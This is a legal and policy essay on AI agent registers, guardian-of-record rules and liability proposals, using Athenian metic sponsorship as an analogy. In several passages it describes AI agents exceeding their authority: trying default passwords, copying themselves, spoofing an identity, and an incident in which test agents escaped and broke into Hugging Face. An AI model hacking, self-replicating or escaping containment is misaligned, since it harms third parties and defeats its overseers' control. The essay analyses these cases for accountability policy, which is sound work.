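### Who does the enforcing

Someone still has to notice the unregistered agent. Athens left it to volunteers to notice unregistered foreigners, which was cheap and in some ways sensible, because a foreigner's neighbours, creditors and business rivals were more likely than any official to know that he had overstayed. Similarly, the factory that lost its price list would probably be the first to discover that the agent responsible had no guardian.

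The drawback is that volunteers tend to pursue people they already dislike. Forsdyke describes the case of Neaera, a former slave whom Apollodorus accused of living as a citizen's wife. She had apparently done so for a long time without trouble, and Apollodorus took an interest in her only when he wanted damaging information about Stephanos, the political rival she lived with. Nobody knows how many others passed as citizens, because those who succeeded left no trace. An unregistered AI agent that skimmed small sums from thousands of accounts might likewise go unnoticed for years, while a harmless one with a jealous competitor would attract a complaint in its first week.

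Volunteers could also use a public charge to settle a private quarrel. *Withdrawing graphai in ancient Athens* describes how Phrastor indicted Stephanos for marrying off a foreign woman to an Athenian. Stephanos was afraid of losing, so he gave up his claim to the dowry and dropped his own suit for the woman's maintenance. Having got what he wanted, Phrastor withdrew the indictment he had supposedly brought on the city's behalf, and the city got nothing.

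Demosthenes accused Aristogeiton of making a living by threatening people with prosecution and taking money to leave them alone. Aristogeiton avoided practised speakers, who could defend themselves, and went after private citizens with no experience of the courts. A metic was presumably an even easier target. Demosthenes was hostile and surely exaggerated, but the scheme would have worked on anyone who feared a trial more than the cost of avoiding it.

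Athens did have some safeguards against frivolous prosecutions. *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law* mentions that magistrates could reject a charge that did not fit the law, and that litigants had to pay court fees. In most public prosecutions, an accuser who won less than a fifth of the jury's votes was fined 1,000 drachmas. But it was a record officials could look up that protected Zobia.

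A register of AI agents that anyone could check in a few seconds would protect the kitchenware trader in the same way. If a rival reported her agent as unregistered, the entry would disprove the claim and she would lose no business. But the register could not settle whether a piece of software counts as an agent at all, or whether she has changed her agent so much that the old entry no longer covers it. If a rival made a complaint of this kind in the week before Christmas, and the complaint alone made suppliers refuse her orders, she might well pay him to withdraw it.

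Letting private parties seize the assets of outlawed agents would make this abuse much more profitable, especially for someone who could generate thousands of complaints. It would be safer to let anyone report an agent but allow only a regulator or court to suspend it. Anyone who knowingly made a false report should have to compensate the trader for lost business.

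## Registering agents that can be copied

Officials can use a register to clear the kitchenware trader of a false report only if they can match her agent to its entry. Matching a metic to a record was usually simple because he had one body and one name, though Lysias's client had to ask around a barber's shop and a cheese market to find out who Pancleon was. The trader's purchasing agent is harder to match because it can run in twenty places at once, and every copy can truthfully give the same name.

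### What an entry would do

*Law at the Speed of AI* sets out the most detailed design for a register of AI agents, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Nobody has yet measured how much harm AULA would prevent, but it is specific enough to apply to the trader.

She would first prove who she is, ideally with a government digital identity. The registrar would then create an entry for her purchasing agent, naming her as the responsible person, and attach a signed mandate listing what the agent may do. Hers might allow it to buy kitchen goods, spend up to £5,000 on an order and hire one other agent to compare freight prices. The agent would also get a credential, a digital certificate that is very hard to forge and that other people's software can check.

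When the agent orders kettles, the supplier's software requests the credential and checks it before dealing with the agent. A valid credential means an identified person is responsible for the agent. In the fifth month, when the agent tries to commit her to the shipment she can't pay for, software on both sides compares the order with her mandate and either refuses it or refers it to her. If it is referred, she turns it down.

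The factory with the stolen price list would benefit much less. The negotiating agent got in by trying a default password, and a login page that accepts default passwords doesn't check an agent's credentials. The factory might still trace the culprit if the agent had shown a credential when it opened negotiations and somebody had kept the record.

Athens gave a foreigner about a month before he needed a sponsor. That would be far too long for software, because many sub-agents finish their work and disappear within minutes. AULA therefore requires an entry from the moment someone creates the agent. It also proposes that governments impose the rule early, because every agent deployed without an entry adds to the number of unregistered agents.

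The European Union already requires providers of certain "high-risk" AI systems to register themselves and their systems in a database before putting the systems on the market or into service. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that most agents probably fall outside the listed categories, and that registration doesn't control what a system does afterwards. Vietnam may go further with a draft law that would give software an electronic identity, which officials could link to its owner or lawful manager.

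Other designs differ in what they record. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and co-authors, proposes an identifier for each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, so that people dealing with it can look up information about it. Kevin Werbach's 2026 article *Agents, Inc.*, which *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises, has three levels of registration. The basic level gives the agent only a unique identifier. The standard level adds its function, the responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is. Full registration adds a bond, money pledged in advance to meet claims, and a contract for resolving disputes. Registering gives deployers some legal protection, whereas Athens simply punished people who had no sponsor.

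Werbach's scheme mostly takes effect after an agent has gone outside its registered function, when someone claims on the bond. AULA is meant to prevent the act. That is better for the trader if it works, but it requires her suppliers to run compatible software, which a small kettle factory may not install. A bond can pay out even if the factory's owners don't know about the register.

### Senator Warner's bill

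The United States may get a different kind of register. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate record, and the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there.

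The June draft of the bill would register *providers*, meaning anyone who operates or offers agents that users authorise to act for them on large online platforms, so a company with ten million agents in service would register once. CyberScoop correctly described the registry as a list of software providers. Other descriptions could give readers the wrong idea. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) promised a Federal Trade Commission registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", and CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* also refers to a registry of agents.

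Someone who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider under the draft bill. The trader might have to register in her own name, which would make her something like a guardian of record for however many agents she ran. But the duty applies only when an agent connects to a platform with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, so she doesn't have to register if her agent buys directly from factories and wholesalers. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill doesn't cover agents that take control of a user's browser and act as the user on the platform, so she could probably avoid registering by giving the agent her password.

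The U.S. Senate draft lets the Commission decide most of what an entry contains, and the Commission could let providers register by vouching for themselves. The Commission, or a certification body it recognises, would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. A provider must register before its agents connect but need not wait for the evaluation, so an agent could apparently operate for about six months on its provider's word.

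The draft also requires agents to keep real-time records of what they do for a user. It gives the user, but not the factory, the right to see these records and have them deleted. If the trader had told her agent to steal the price list, she could also have told it to erase the evidence. A court might order her or the provider to hand over whatever was left.

The bill's official purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed guardian rule. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes it as "an e-commerce consumer protection intervention", and a list of providers is enough for that. The bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

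### New models and new guardians

An entry can go out of date without the trader doing anything, because the AI company may update its model and change how her agent behaves. For military systems, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying the entry to the exact state of the model and rechecking it in use. Under this proposal, the system could lose its authority to act if the model learned something new without authorisation.

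That makes sense for a weapon whose legality somebody has to review. It would be a nuisance for a shop, because suppliers would refuse the trader's orders after every update until she had registered again. Car registration suggests a better arrangement, since a car keeps its number plate when the owner replaces the engine, though it may need a new inspection. After an update, the entry could still tie the agent to the trader, while any certificate of its behavior would lapse.

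Replacing the guardian is easier, at least while the old one is alive. Australia's defence department requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and officers must document every transfer of that responsibility. AULA would record such a transfer as a signed and dated amendment to the agent's mandate. If the trader sold her shop, she and the buyer could sign an amendment, and a supplier with an unpaid bill could find out which of them was responsible when the agent placed the order. No record survives of a comparable procedure for Athenian sponsors.

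### Which AI did it?

So far the register has had to deal with only a single agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in 2030 in which an agent copies itself. A householder's Claude app offers to speed up his internet connection, and he taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some test the network, and others consult a service based on GPT-7. A group of small open-source Qwen agents examines his router and surveys nearby access points, while his Alexa coordinates with the rest. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that the connection could be 60 per cent better and offers him the technical details, which he declines.

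Three months later, two FBI agents knock at his door. His network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, because one or more AIs had entered default credentials. He asks Claude to investigate and learns that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, an AI-powered network mapping service, and that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routes. The Qwen agents no longer exist, MeshBoost claims that its AIs only relay what users provide, and nobody admits to owning the agent that authorised the route.

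The story raises questions of thin identity (whose software did what) and thick identity (how many separate agents there were). The householder's eighteen Claudes might be one agent, since they began as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The Qwen agents might also be agents or just extensions of the larger models.

A complete register would help a lot with thin identity here. It would make the eighteen Claudes traceable to the householder, and its entries for the Qwen agents would outlast the agents. The mysterious Claude's name and build number are weak evidence, because any software can display them. A credential would lead to a person, and the lack of one would have given the other agents a reason to ignore its routing. But the contractor's network would have let the intruder in anyway, since it required only a password.

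Finding the person does not show that he did anything wrong. In one version of their scenario, Arbel and colleagues suppose that an American user tricked GPT-7 into building a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and that fifteen Qwen agents working for it trapped an innocent Claude. In another version, nobody meant any harm, and a sub-agent assumed that the access points were open to the public. The register would produce the same list of names in both cases, and a court would have to decide whether anyone on it was at fault.

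Even careful owners have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace, because they can't be sued over an agent that nobody can trace to them. Agents are also easy to disguise. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new AI instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity. This is a good argument for compulsory registration, since the owners with the most to hide are the least likely to register voluntarily.

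Arbel and colleagues think thick identity is the more urgent problem. They imagine a legal system that could hold only Walmart liable if one of its employees went on a killing spree. Walmart's managers often could not foresee or stop such killings, but the employee could choose not to commit them. Arbel and colleagues likewise want the law to be able to penalise an AI agent directly, which requires knowing which agent to penalise. They propose doing this through companies that humans own and AIs run.

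A guardian rule can work even when it is less clear where one agent ends and another begins. If the trader is responsible for everything her software does, it makes no difference to the factory whether one agent or twenty took its price list. The number of agents matters only when the law imposes something on each agent separately, such as a spending limit, a bond or a suspension.

### Twenty sub-agents

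Suppose the trader registers her purchasing agent, and one afternoon it starts twenty sub-agents that compare freight prices and finish by evening. The number of entries she needs varies a good deal between designs.

| Design | What gets an entry | Entries for the agent and its twenty sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and co-authors' IDs | Each running instance | 21 |
| Werbach's tiers | Each agent | 1 or 21, depending on whether a sub-agent counts as an agent |
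| AULA | Each agent, with sub-agents listed under the agent that created them | 21 |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Each provider | 1, or none if the agent avoids large platforms |
| EU database | Each listed high-risk system and its provider | None |
| Strict guardian rule | Each agent in service | 21, all with the trader's name |

Software can create twenty-one entries in moments, so they need not be a burden. Under AULA each sub-agent gets its own entry and a credential with no more authority than its parent's. If the trader withdraws the purchasing agent's authority, all twenty sub-agents lose theirs too. The parent's software also does not pass on business for any sub-agent without an entry.

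Spending limits are harder to get right. If each of the 21 agents may spend £5,000, the trader could owe £105,000, so AULA also caps the group's total spending. Bonds raise a similar problem for Werbach. A £500 bond for each agent would tie up £10,500 for an afternoon's price comparison, while a single £500 bond would have to cover the mistakes of all 21.

The trader's attention is limited as well. If every agent refers its doubtful orders to her, she will soon approve them without reading them. AULA caps the number of referrals from a group and can stop the group from creating more agents until she has caught up. It also bars an agent from approving requests from sub-agents it created. These rules are sensible, but they assume that she reads the referrals below the cap.

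An old legal rule bars a human agent from delegating his authority without the principal's permission, and both AULA and Warner's U.S. Senate draft adapt it to software. Under AULA, the trader decides in advance whether her agent may create others, how many, and whether those may create more. Warner's draft requires her specific permission before her agent transfers authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity". If "operated by another entity" applies to the whole list, her agent needs no permission to delegate to her own twenty sub-agents, but if it applies only to "artificial intelligence system", she may have to approve all twenty. On either reading, her agent would have needed her permission to hire the foreign firm's negotiating agent, and she might then have asked who the firm was.

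Someone who copies an agent's files without registering the copy may also copy its credential, as if a metic's double had turned up at the sales office with the same tax record. AULA addresses this by keeping the credential in a special chip from which nobody can extract it, but this protects only devices that have the chip.

Mergers are even more awkward. If the trader's agent and a supplier's agent pool their memories and continue as one agent, that agent has two owners. AULA allows an entry to name more than one responsible person. Under a rule requiring a single guardian, the two owners would have to choose one, and it might be better to forbid such mergers until they had.

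### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. Davis Wright Tremaine, which gives these dates, also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted more than 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR attributed the attack itself to about 700 of them.

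So the public learned the source only five days after the announcement, from the company responsible. A register would probably have made little difference. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so a duty that begins when an agent enters service would not have applied to them. Warner cited the incident when he introduced his bill, but its register would not have covered them either, because nobody had authorised them to act for a user on a platform. AULA would have required entries from the start, but an agent that is breaking in has no reason to show its credential.

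Even if every agent had carried a visible identifier, investigators would only have found over 1,200 entries leading to one company. That might have saved five days. The identifiers would have been far more useful if OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing, or had decided to keep quiet.

*Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including this one. The state accuses OpenAI of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. It did not need a register to identify the company as a defendant. If a guardian rule also covered agents still being tested, OpenAI would have had to name one human for each agent, and it isn't obvious who that should have been. The engineer who started the test was presumably easy to identify but could hardly have paid for the damage.

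### Agents without a guardian

Many agents without a guardian will have lost the one they had. If the trader dies, for example, her agent may go on ordering kettles. The simplest protection is a credential that expires unless the guardian renews it, say every ninety days. Her suppliers would then start refusing the agent's orders within three months, and her executors would have a good reason to investigate. Avishka Wickramaratna's 2026 proposal for "registered AI entities", which *Law at the Speed of AI* also describes, includes an expiry date among each agent's permissions.

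The same device works when a company dissolves or a guardian disappears. If customers check credentials, it would even put pressure on the agent that Leibo and colleagues imagine, which earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. The company renting out the servers, which receives a payment every month, could also ask for proof that a living person or an existing company is responsible for the account.

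When a guardian dies, the registry should keep the agent's entry and mark it "guardian vacant". Leibo and colleagues want each AI to have an "address", a stable way to identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it, even if it has no owner. They suggest that registration with a trusted authority could provide one. The vacant entry would do this reasonably well, since a supplier could see that something was wrong and a court would know which agent to stop.

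Agents built on open-weight models are harder to register, because the developers publish the model's files for anyone to download and run. Such an agent usually has an owner, the person who set it running, but there may be no AI company that knows who that is. A victim may be unable to identify the owner even if the two are neighbors. Leibo and colleagues add that the code around the model may come from volunteers all over the world, none of whom is clearly responsible for what it does.

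Some agents may never have a guardian in any useful sense. Anthropic researchers warned in October 2026 that AI models may be capable of copying themselves without access to a data centre. The person who started the first copy may not know where the fiftieth is running. Under AULA, his mandate could make him liable for unregistered copies, which would give him a reason to prevent them but wouldn't help anyone find them.

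*Law at the Speed of AI* concedes that its design cannot stop an open-weight model from spreading to computers outside the system. AULA can only reduce what such a copy obtains from banks, suppliers and other agents that check credentials. That would matter much more to a copy that needed to rent servers or sell its work than to one running on hijacked home computers, where the owners pay for the electricity.

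### Privacy

A public list of agents with their owners' names would let a rival see that the trader had set up an agent to negotiate with factories abroad. Someone who used an agent to look for a divorce lawyer before telling her husband, or to send documents to a journalist, could have more to lose from an official record.

AULA's reply is the name-blind register, in which only the registrar knows who is responsible for an agent. This hides the name from the rival and the husband, but it doesn't satisfy someone who fears the state. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registrar that is independent of AI companies and deployers and owes a duty of confidentiality to a court or regulator. How much this would reassure someone who fears the state depends on the country.

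Even if the name is hidden, the registrar can work out whom the trader buys from and how often if every supplier contacts the register before accepting an order. Mobile driving licences already avoid this problem, since a shop can verify one without contacting the authority that issued it. No country's digital identity system yet offers the same for AI agents. However, a supplier who doesn't contact the register may accept a credential that a court suspended an hour ago. Credentials that last only a day or so would limit the damage.

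The best protection is probably to leave most agents out of the register. Chan and his co-authors thought IDs were most warranted for AI systems that could have a large effect on the world, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people. A register limited to agents that spend money, make contracts or approach strangers would leave out the agent used to search for a divorce lawyer. It would include the trader's purchasing agent, and the factory could then ask a court for the trader's name if it could show that her agent was connected to the theft.

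## What the named human would owe

After a court gives the factory the trader's name, the factory still has to work out what she owes, because the register doesn't specify it. "Guardian of record" could describe at least five jobs, only some of which involve paying anyone.

### Five jobs under one title

The lightest job is that of a contact, who accepts legal papers for someone hard to reach so that a lawsuit can begin. The AI LEAD Act, a US bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create this job for foreign AI companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent for service of process before making an AI system available in the United States. The Attorney General would publish a list of these agents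 and could go to court to stop a developer who had not appointed one. The contact doesn't have to supervise the AI or pay if the developer loses.

A supervisor has to take care. As supervisor, the trader would have to set a spending limit, read the warnings from her bank and switch off an agent that misbehaved. Under this rule, called negligence liability, she would pay for harm only if she neglected these duties.

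A surety promises to pay if somebody else doesn't. A father who guarantees his daughter's rent, for example, needs enough money to cover it, but he doesn't need to inspect her flat.

An owner can sell a thing, profit from it or get rid of it. Owners often have to pay for harm their property causes, though ownership alone doesn't always make them liable. If a thief crashes the trader's van into a shop window, the shopkeeper generally can't make the trader pay for the glass.

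Finally, a guardian in the ordinary sense looks after a ward, such as an orphaned child, and owes his duties mainly to the ward. If the child breaks a neighbour's window, the guardian may have to pay if he supervised the child badly, but in English law he does not have to pay merely because he is the guardian.

Leibo and colleagues draw a related distinction between what an entity owes society and what society owes the entity. A ship that a court can seize is an example of the first, because the purpose of seizing it is to make somebody pay for the harm it causes. The Whanganui River is an example of the second, because in Māori thought it is an ancestor that has already done its duty by shaping the lives of the people around it, and they owe it guardianship in return.

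They also imagine an AI that might need a guardian of this kind. A family talks for decades to a program trained on the diaries, messages and videos of a dead matriarch, and it helps settle their quarrels. Her great-grandchildren might come to feel a duty to look after it. Someone with that duty might have to stop a cousin from rewriting the program's memories to favour his side of the family, whereas an owner could rewrite them himself.

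Nobody needs to protect the kitchenware agent in this way. If it overspends, the trader may delete it, and her suppliers would probably welcome that. The title "guardian of record" is therefore slightly misleading, since the proposal is about what she owes to outsiders.

The Athenian sponsor was closest to a contact, though even that may overstate his role. Lysias's client summoned Pancleon in person at the cloth-cleaner's shop, and no surviving source shows a sponsor accepting a summons for his metic. Historians who give the sponsor a larger role tend to see him as a protector, which is closer to a guardian than to a surety. Zobia's sponsor, for example, appeared as a witness to what had happened to her. The surviving evidence shows sponsors helping their metics, but not people their metics had harmed.

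### Who chose whom

A metic chose his sponsor and then worked and traded for himself. The trader, by contrast, chose her AI purchasing agent, and it acts for her.

Making the trader pay for her agent's losses is easier to justify than making an Athenian sponsor pay a foreigner's debts. The sponsor was doing the foreigner a favour, and no source records him receiving a share of the foreigner's profits, so holding him liable would have been harsh. The trader runs her agent because it saves her time and finds her cheap kettles. If she keeps the gains when it does well, she has a weaker complaint about bearing the losses when it does badly.

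TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired human writers would be liable for inaccuracies in their work, he says, and it would be bound by contracts that its human agent signed.

LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that vicarious liability still leaves a gap, because it makes an employer liable for a wrong committed by an employee, and software can't commit one.

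A legislature could fill the gap without making software a person. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay, whose paper the law firm Jones Walker summarises, separate whether something is a legal person from whose act the law considers its conduct to be. A statute could provide that whatever the purchasing agent does counts as the trader's own act. A court would then ask whether she would have done wrong by doing it herself. Guessing a factory's password would be wrong, while paying too much for kettles would only be a bad bargain.

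Who chose whom matters less once agents start hiring other agents. The trader never picked the negotiating agent that stole the price list and had never heard of the firm behind it. She stood to profit from the negotiation, so there is some reason to hold her liable, but there is more reason to hold the firm that chose the agent liable.

Because the agent acts for the named human, its mistakes often hurt her first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent someone's money without authorisation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives a milder example: a user tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. A rule that makes the named human pay is useless in these cases, because she would be claiming against herself. She needs a claim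 against the developer or whoever sold her the service.

### The case for existing law

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules.

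A regulator who writes detailed rules has to guess which precautions will work, and the guess may be out of date within months. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for the cheapest precautions itself, and to keep looking as its models change. Liability also doesn't require officials to predict every kind of accident.

Some critics of the administration accept part of this. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could both support civil claims over AI.

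But a threat of liability works only if people know who would be liable. Bessent's remark points to developers. Under an earlier federal policy framework described in The Fulcrum, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. The two positions are consistent, but an AI company will naturally call as many accidents misuse as it can. If the trader told her agent to get the factory's "best price by any means", the company would say that she had misused the agent.

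Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that both the developer and the person deploying a model affect how it behaves, and that courts have few precedents for dividing the blame. She quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Meanwhile, the administration has relied partly on warnings. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify what would happen if they didn't.

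Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has a more basic doubt. He told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. If the trader's agent tries a default password on its own initiative, neither the trader nor the AI company intended it. Ohm made the same point to the senators about hacking laws, which were written with human offenders in mind.

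Neither of them has given up on liability. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil argues that liability is a suitable tool because AI harms will probably be concentrated enough, and traceable enough to particular systems and the people behind them. But he thinks existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms, so *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil 2026) proposes changing the law rather than replacing it.

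The need to prove intent is mainly a problem for prosecutors. A factory that sues the trader for negligence has to show only that she was careless. The gap in civil law appears when everyone was reasonably careful and the harm happened anyway. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, raises this case in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. If reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties, negligence law may be inadequate to deal with it.

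LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm would hold both developers and deployers strictly liable when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury. Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute. Neither change would clearly help the factory, because it lost a price list and is a business, not a consumer.

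### What the bills would change

Several bills and drafts would make someone pay for harm done by AI agents, but they differ on who. To compare them, suppose the trader's own purchasing agent had stolen the price list without help from the foreign firm's agent.

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking statute. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would face criminal and civil liability if he knew his agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if he knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

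The difference between "knew" and "should have known" matters a lot to the trader. She had no idea that her agent would try passwords, so she would probably owe nothing. The AI company almost certainly knows that its model can hack, because companies test for this, and the argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the unaffordable shipment.

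Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would go further against developers. Stanciuc reports that it would hold them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, and the factory is a third party. If the final version covers this kind of loss, the factory could sue the AI company without knowing how it trained or tested the model.

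The AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 in the U.S. Congress, would adapt product liability to AI. According to Drug & Device Law (2025), a legal blog, it would allow four kinds of claim: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The bill would cover harm to businesses as well as consumers.

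Under this bill the trader is a deployer, since she operates the system for her own commercial use. She would count as a developer if she substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Writing instructions for a purchasing agent is probably not a substantial modification, but retraining the model on her own sales records might be. The court would have to dismiss the case against her if she had done neither and the AI company was solvent and before the court.

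She would be much worse off if the AI company was bankrupt or beyond the court's jurisdiction. Under the bill, she would then stand in for the company and could owe everything it would have owed. She could ask the company to reimburse her, but nobody could collect from it in the first place. In effect, the bill makes her a surety for her supplier. This usefully gives deployers a reason to avoid obscure developers with no assets, but a shopkeeper is poorly placed to judge whether an AI company will still be solvent in three years.

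The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, exempts the guardian. It would impose strict liability only on companies that develop the most powerful models, defined partly by the computation used in training, and only for catastrophes. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted on its own. If it published a model's files, it would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that the model or its derivatives caused.

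The European Union has gone furthest in changing the law. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can generally claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The liable party resembles a guardian of record with money, but it is usually a company and answers for the product rather than for each agent.

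The directive compensates only human beings. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property that people use only for work, or data that they use for work, even if they also use it privately. A factory that lost a price list would have to rely on national law instead.

| Proposal or law | Who would pay | When | What the trader would probably owe the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
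| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operator or developer | Hacking the operator knew about, or the developer should have guarded against | Nothing, unless she knew |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm by an agent, even if the developer took care | Nothing under the developer rule |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, sometimes deployer | Negligence, broken promise or dangerous defect | Nothing, unless she modified or misused the system or the developer cannot pay |
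| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developer of a very powerful model | Catastrophe | Nothing |
| EU directive | Manufacturer, or a stand-in if it is abroad | Defect that harms a person | Nothing |

The American proposals are still some way from becoming law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes the Hawley–Murphy bill as introduced, but in their own release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators say only that they had announced it. Trahan calls the CLAIM Act a discussion draft in her release of 7 October. Bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

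None of these measures would make the trader pay merely because her name was in a register. Most target developers, who have more money and more control over how a model behaves. The Future of Life Institute also argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or fix the model. Its model bill and the AI LEAD Act would restrict such contracts. A guardian rule that made the trader pay for everything could undermine those restrictions by shifting liability away from developers through statute instead of contract.

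Still, developer liability has gaps. The AI company can't see that she gave her agent full access to her business account, or that she hasn't read a summary since March. Product liability may also not cover agents a company has never released, like those that broke into Hugging Face during testing. Ramakrishnan, in a law review article on developers' negligence, lists internal deployment among the limits on its scope. A duty on the deployer makes sense for what she controls, provided she can pay.

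### A guardian who can't pay

Suppose an American guardian's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and monitoring software that costs $5,000 a year would halve that chance. The software would reduce the expected harm from $20,000 a year to $10,000, so it is worth its cost.

A guardian who has more than $1 million and is strictly liable for the harm will buy the software, because it costs $5,000 and reduces her expected payment by $10,000. A guardian with $50,000 will not buy it if she cares only about money. She can lose at most $50,000, however bad the accident, so spending $5,000 on monitoring would reduce her expected payment by only $500, from $1,000 to $500.

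This is the judgment-proof problem, and a stricter rule does not solve it. A court could order her to pay $1 million or $10 million, and she would still have only $50,000. She might lose even less, because bankruptcy law often lets people keep some of their property.

Negligence does a little better here. Assume courts can tell whether she monitored and treat a failure to monitor as careless. She then owes nothing after an accident if she monitored, but if she doesn't monitor, she faces a 2% chance of losing everything she has, up to $1 million. Monitoring therefore saves her, on average, 2% of her assets under negligence but only 1% under strict liability.

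| Guardian's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does she spend $5,000 on monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500 | $1,000 | No, under either rule |
| $300,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | Only under negligence |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $20,000 | Yes, under both |

Strict liability leads the guardian to monitor the agent only if she has more than $500,000, while negligence does so if she has more than $250,000. But negligence is worse for victims when the guardian was careful, because they get nothing. It also requires courts to know what careful monitoring looks like, and there isn't yet much agreement about that for AI agents.

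The guardian with $50,000 also has too much incentive to run the agent at all. Suppose it earns her $3,000 a year. Under strict liability she expects to pay $1,000 for accidents, so she comes out $2,000 ahead, while other people bear the remaining $19,000 of expected harm. The register would show her as fully compliant even though she would be running an agent that does far more damage than it is worth.

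Compulsory insurance changes her calculation. Suppose nobody may register an agent like this without $1 million of cover, and insurers charge exactly the expected loss. The premium is then $20,000 without monitoring and $10,000 with it, so she saves $10,000 by monitoring, as the rich guardian does. Her total cost is $15,000 a year, so she gives up the agent unless it earns at least that much. If there is an accident, the victim receives the full $1 million.

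The insurance has to be compulsory because she would not buy it voluntarily. She would be paying at least $10,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of only $1,000 from her own assets. The register could enforce the requirement cheaply. If her policy lapsed, her agent's credential would lapse too, and suppliers would refuse its orders.

The amount of cover matters as well. If the law required only $250,000, monitoring would save her $2,500 on the premium and $500 on her own exposure above the limit. That total of $3,000 is less than the $5,000 monitoring costs, so she wouldn't monitor. On these numbers, the cover and her own assets together have to exceed $500,000. If a legislature set a low minimum to spare small businesses, the insurance requirement might add paperwork but do little for safety.

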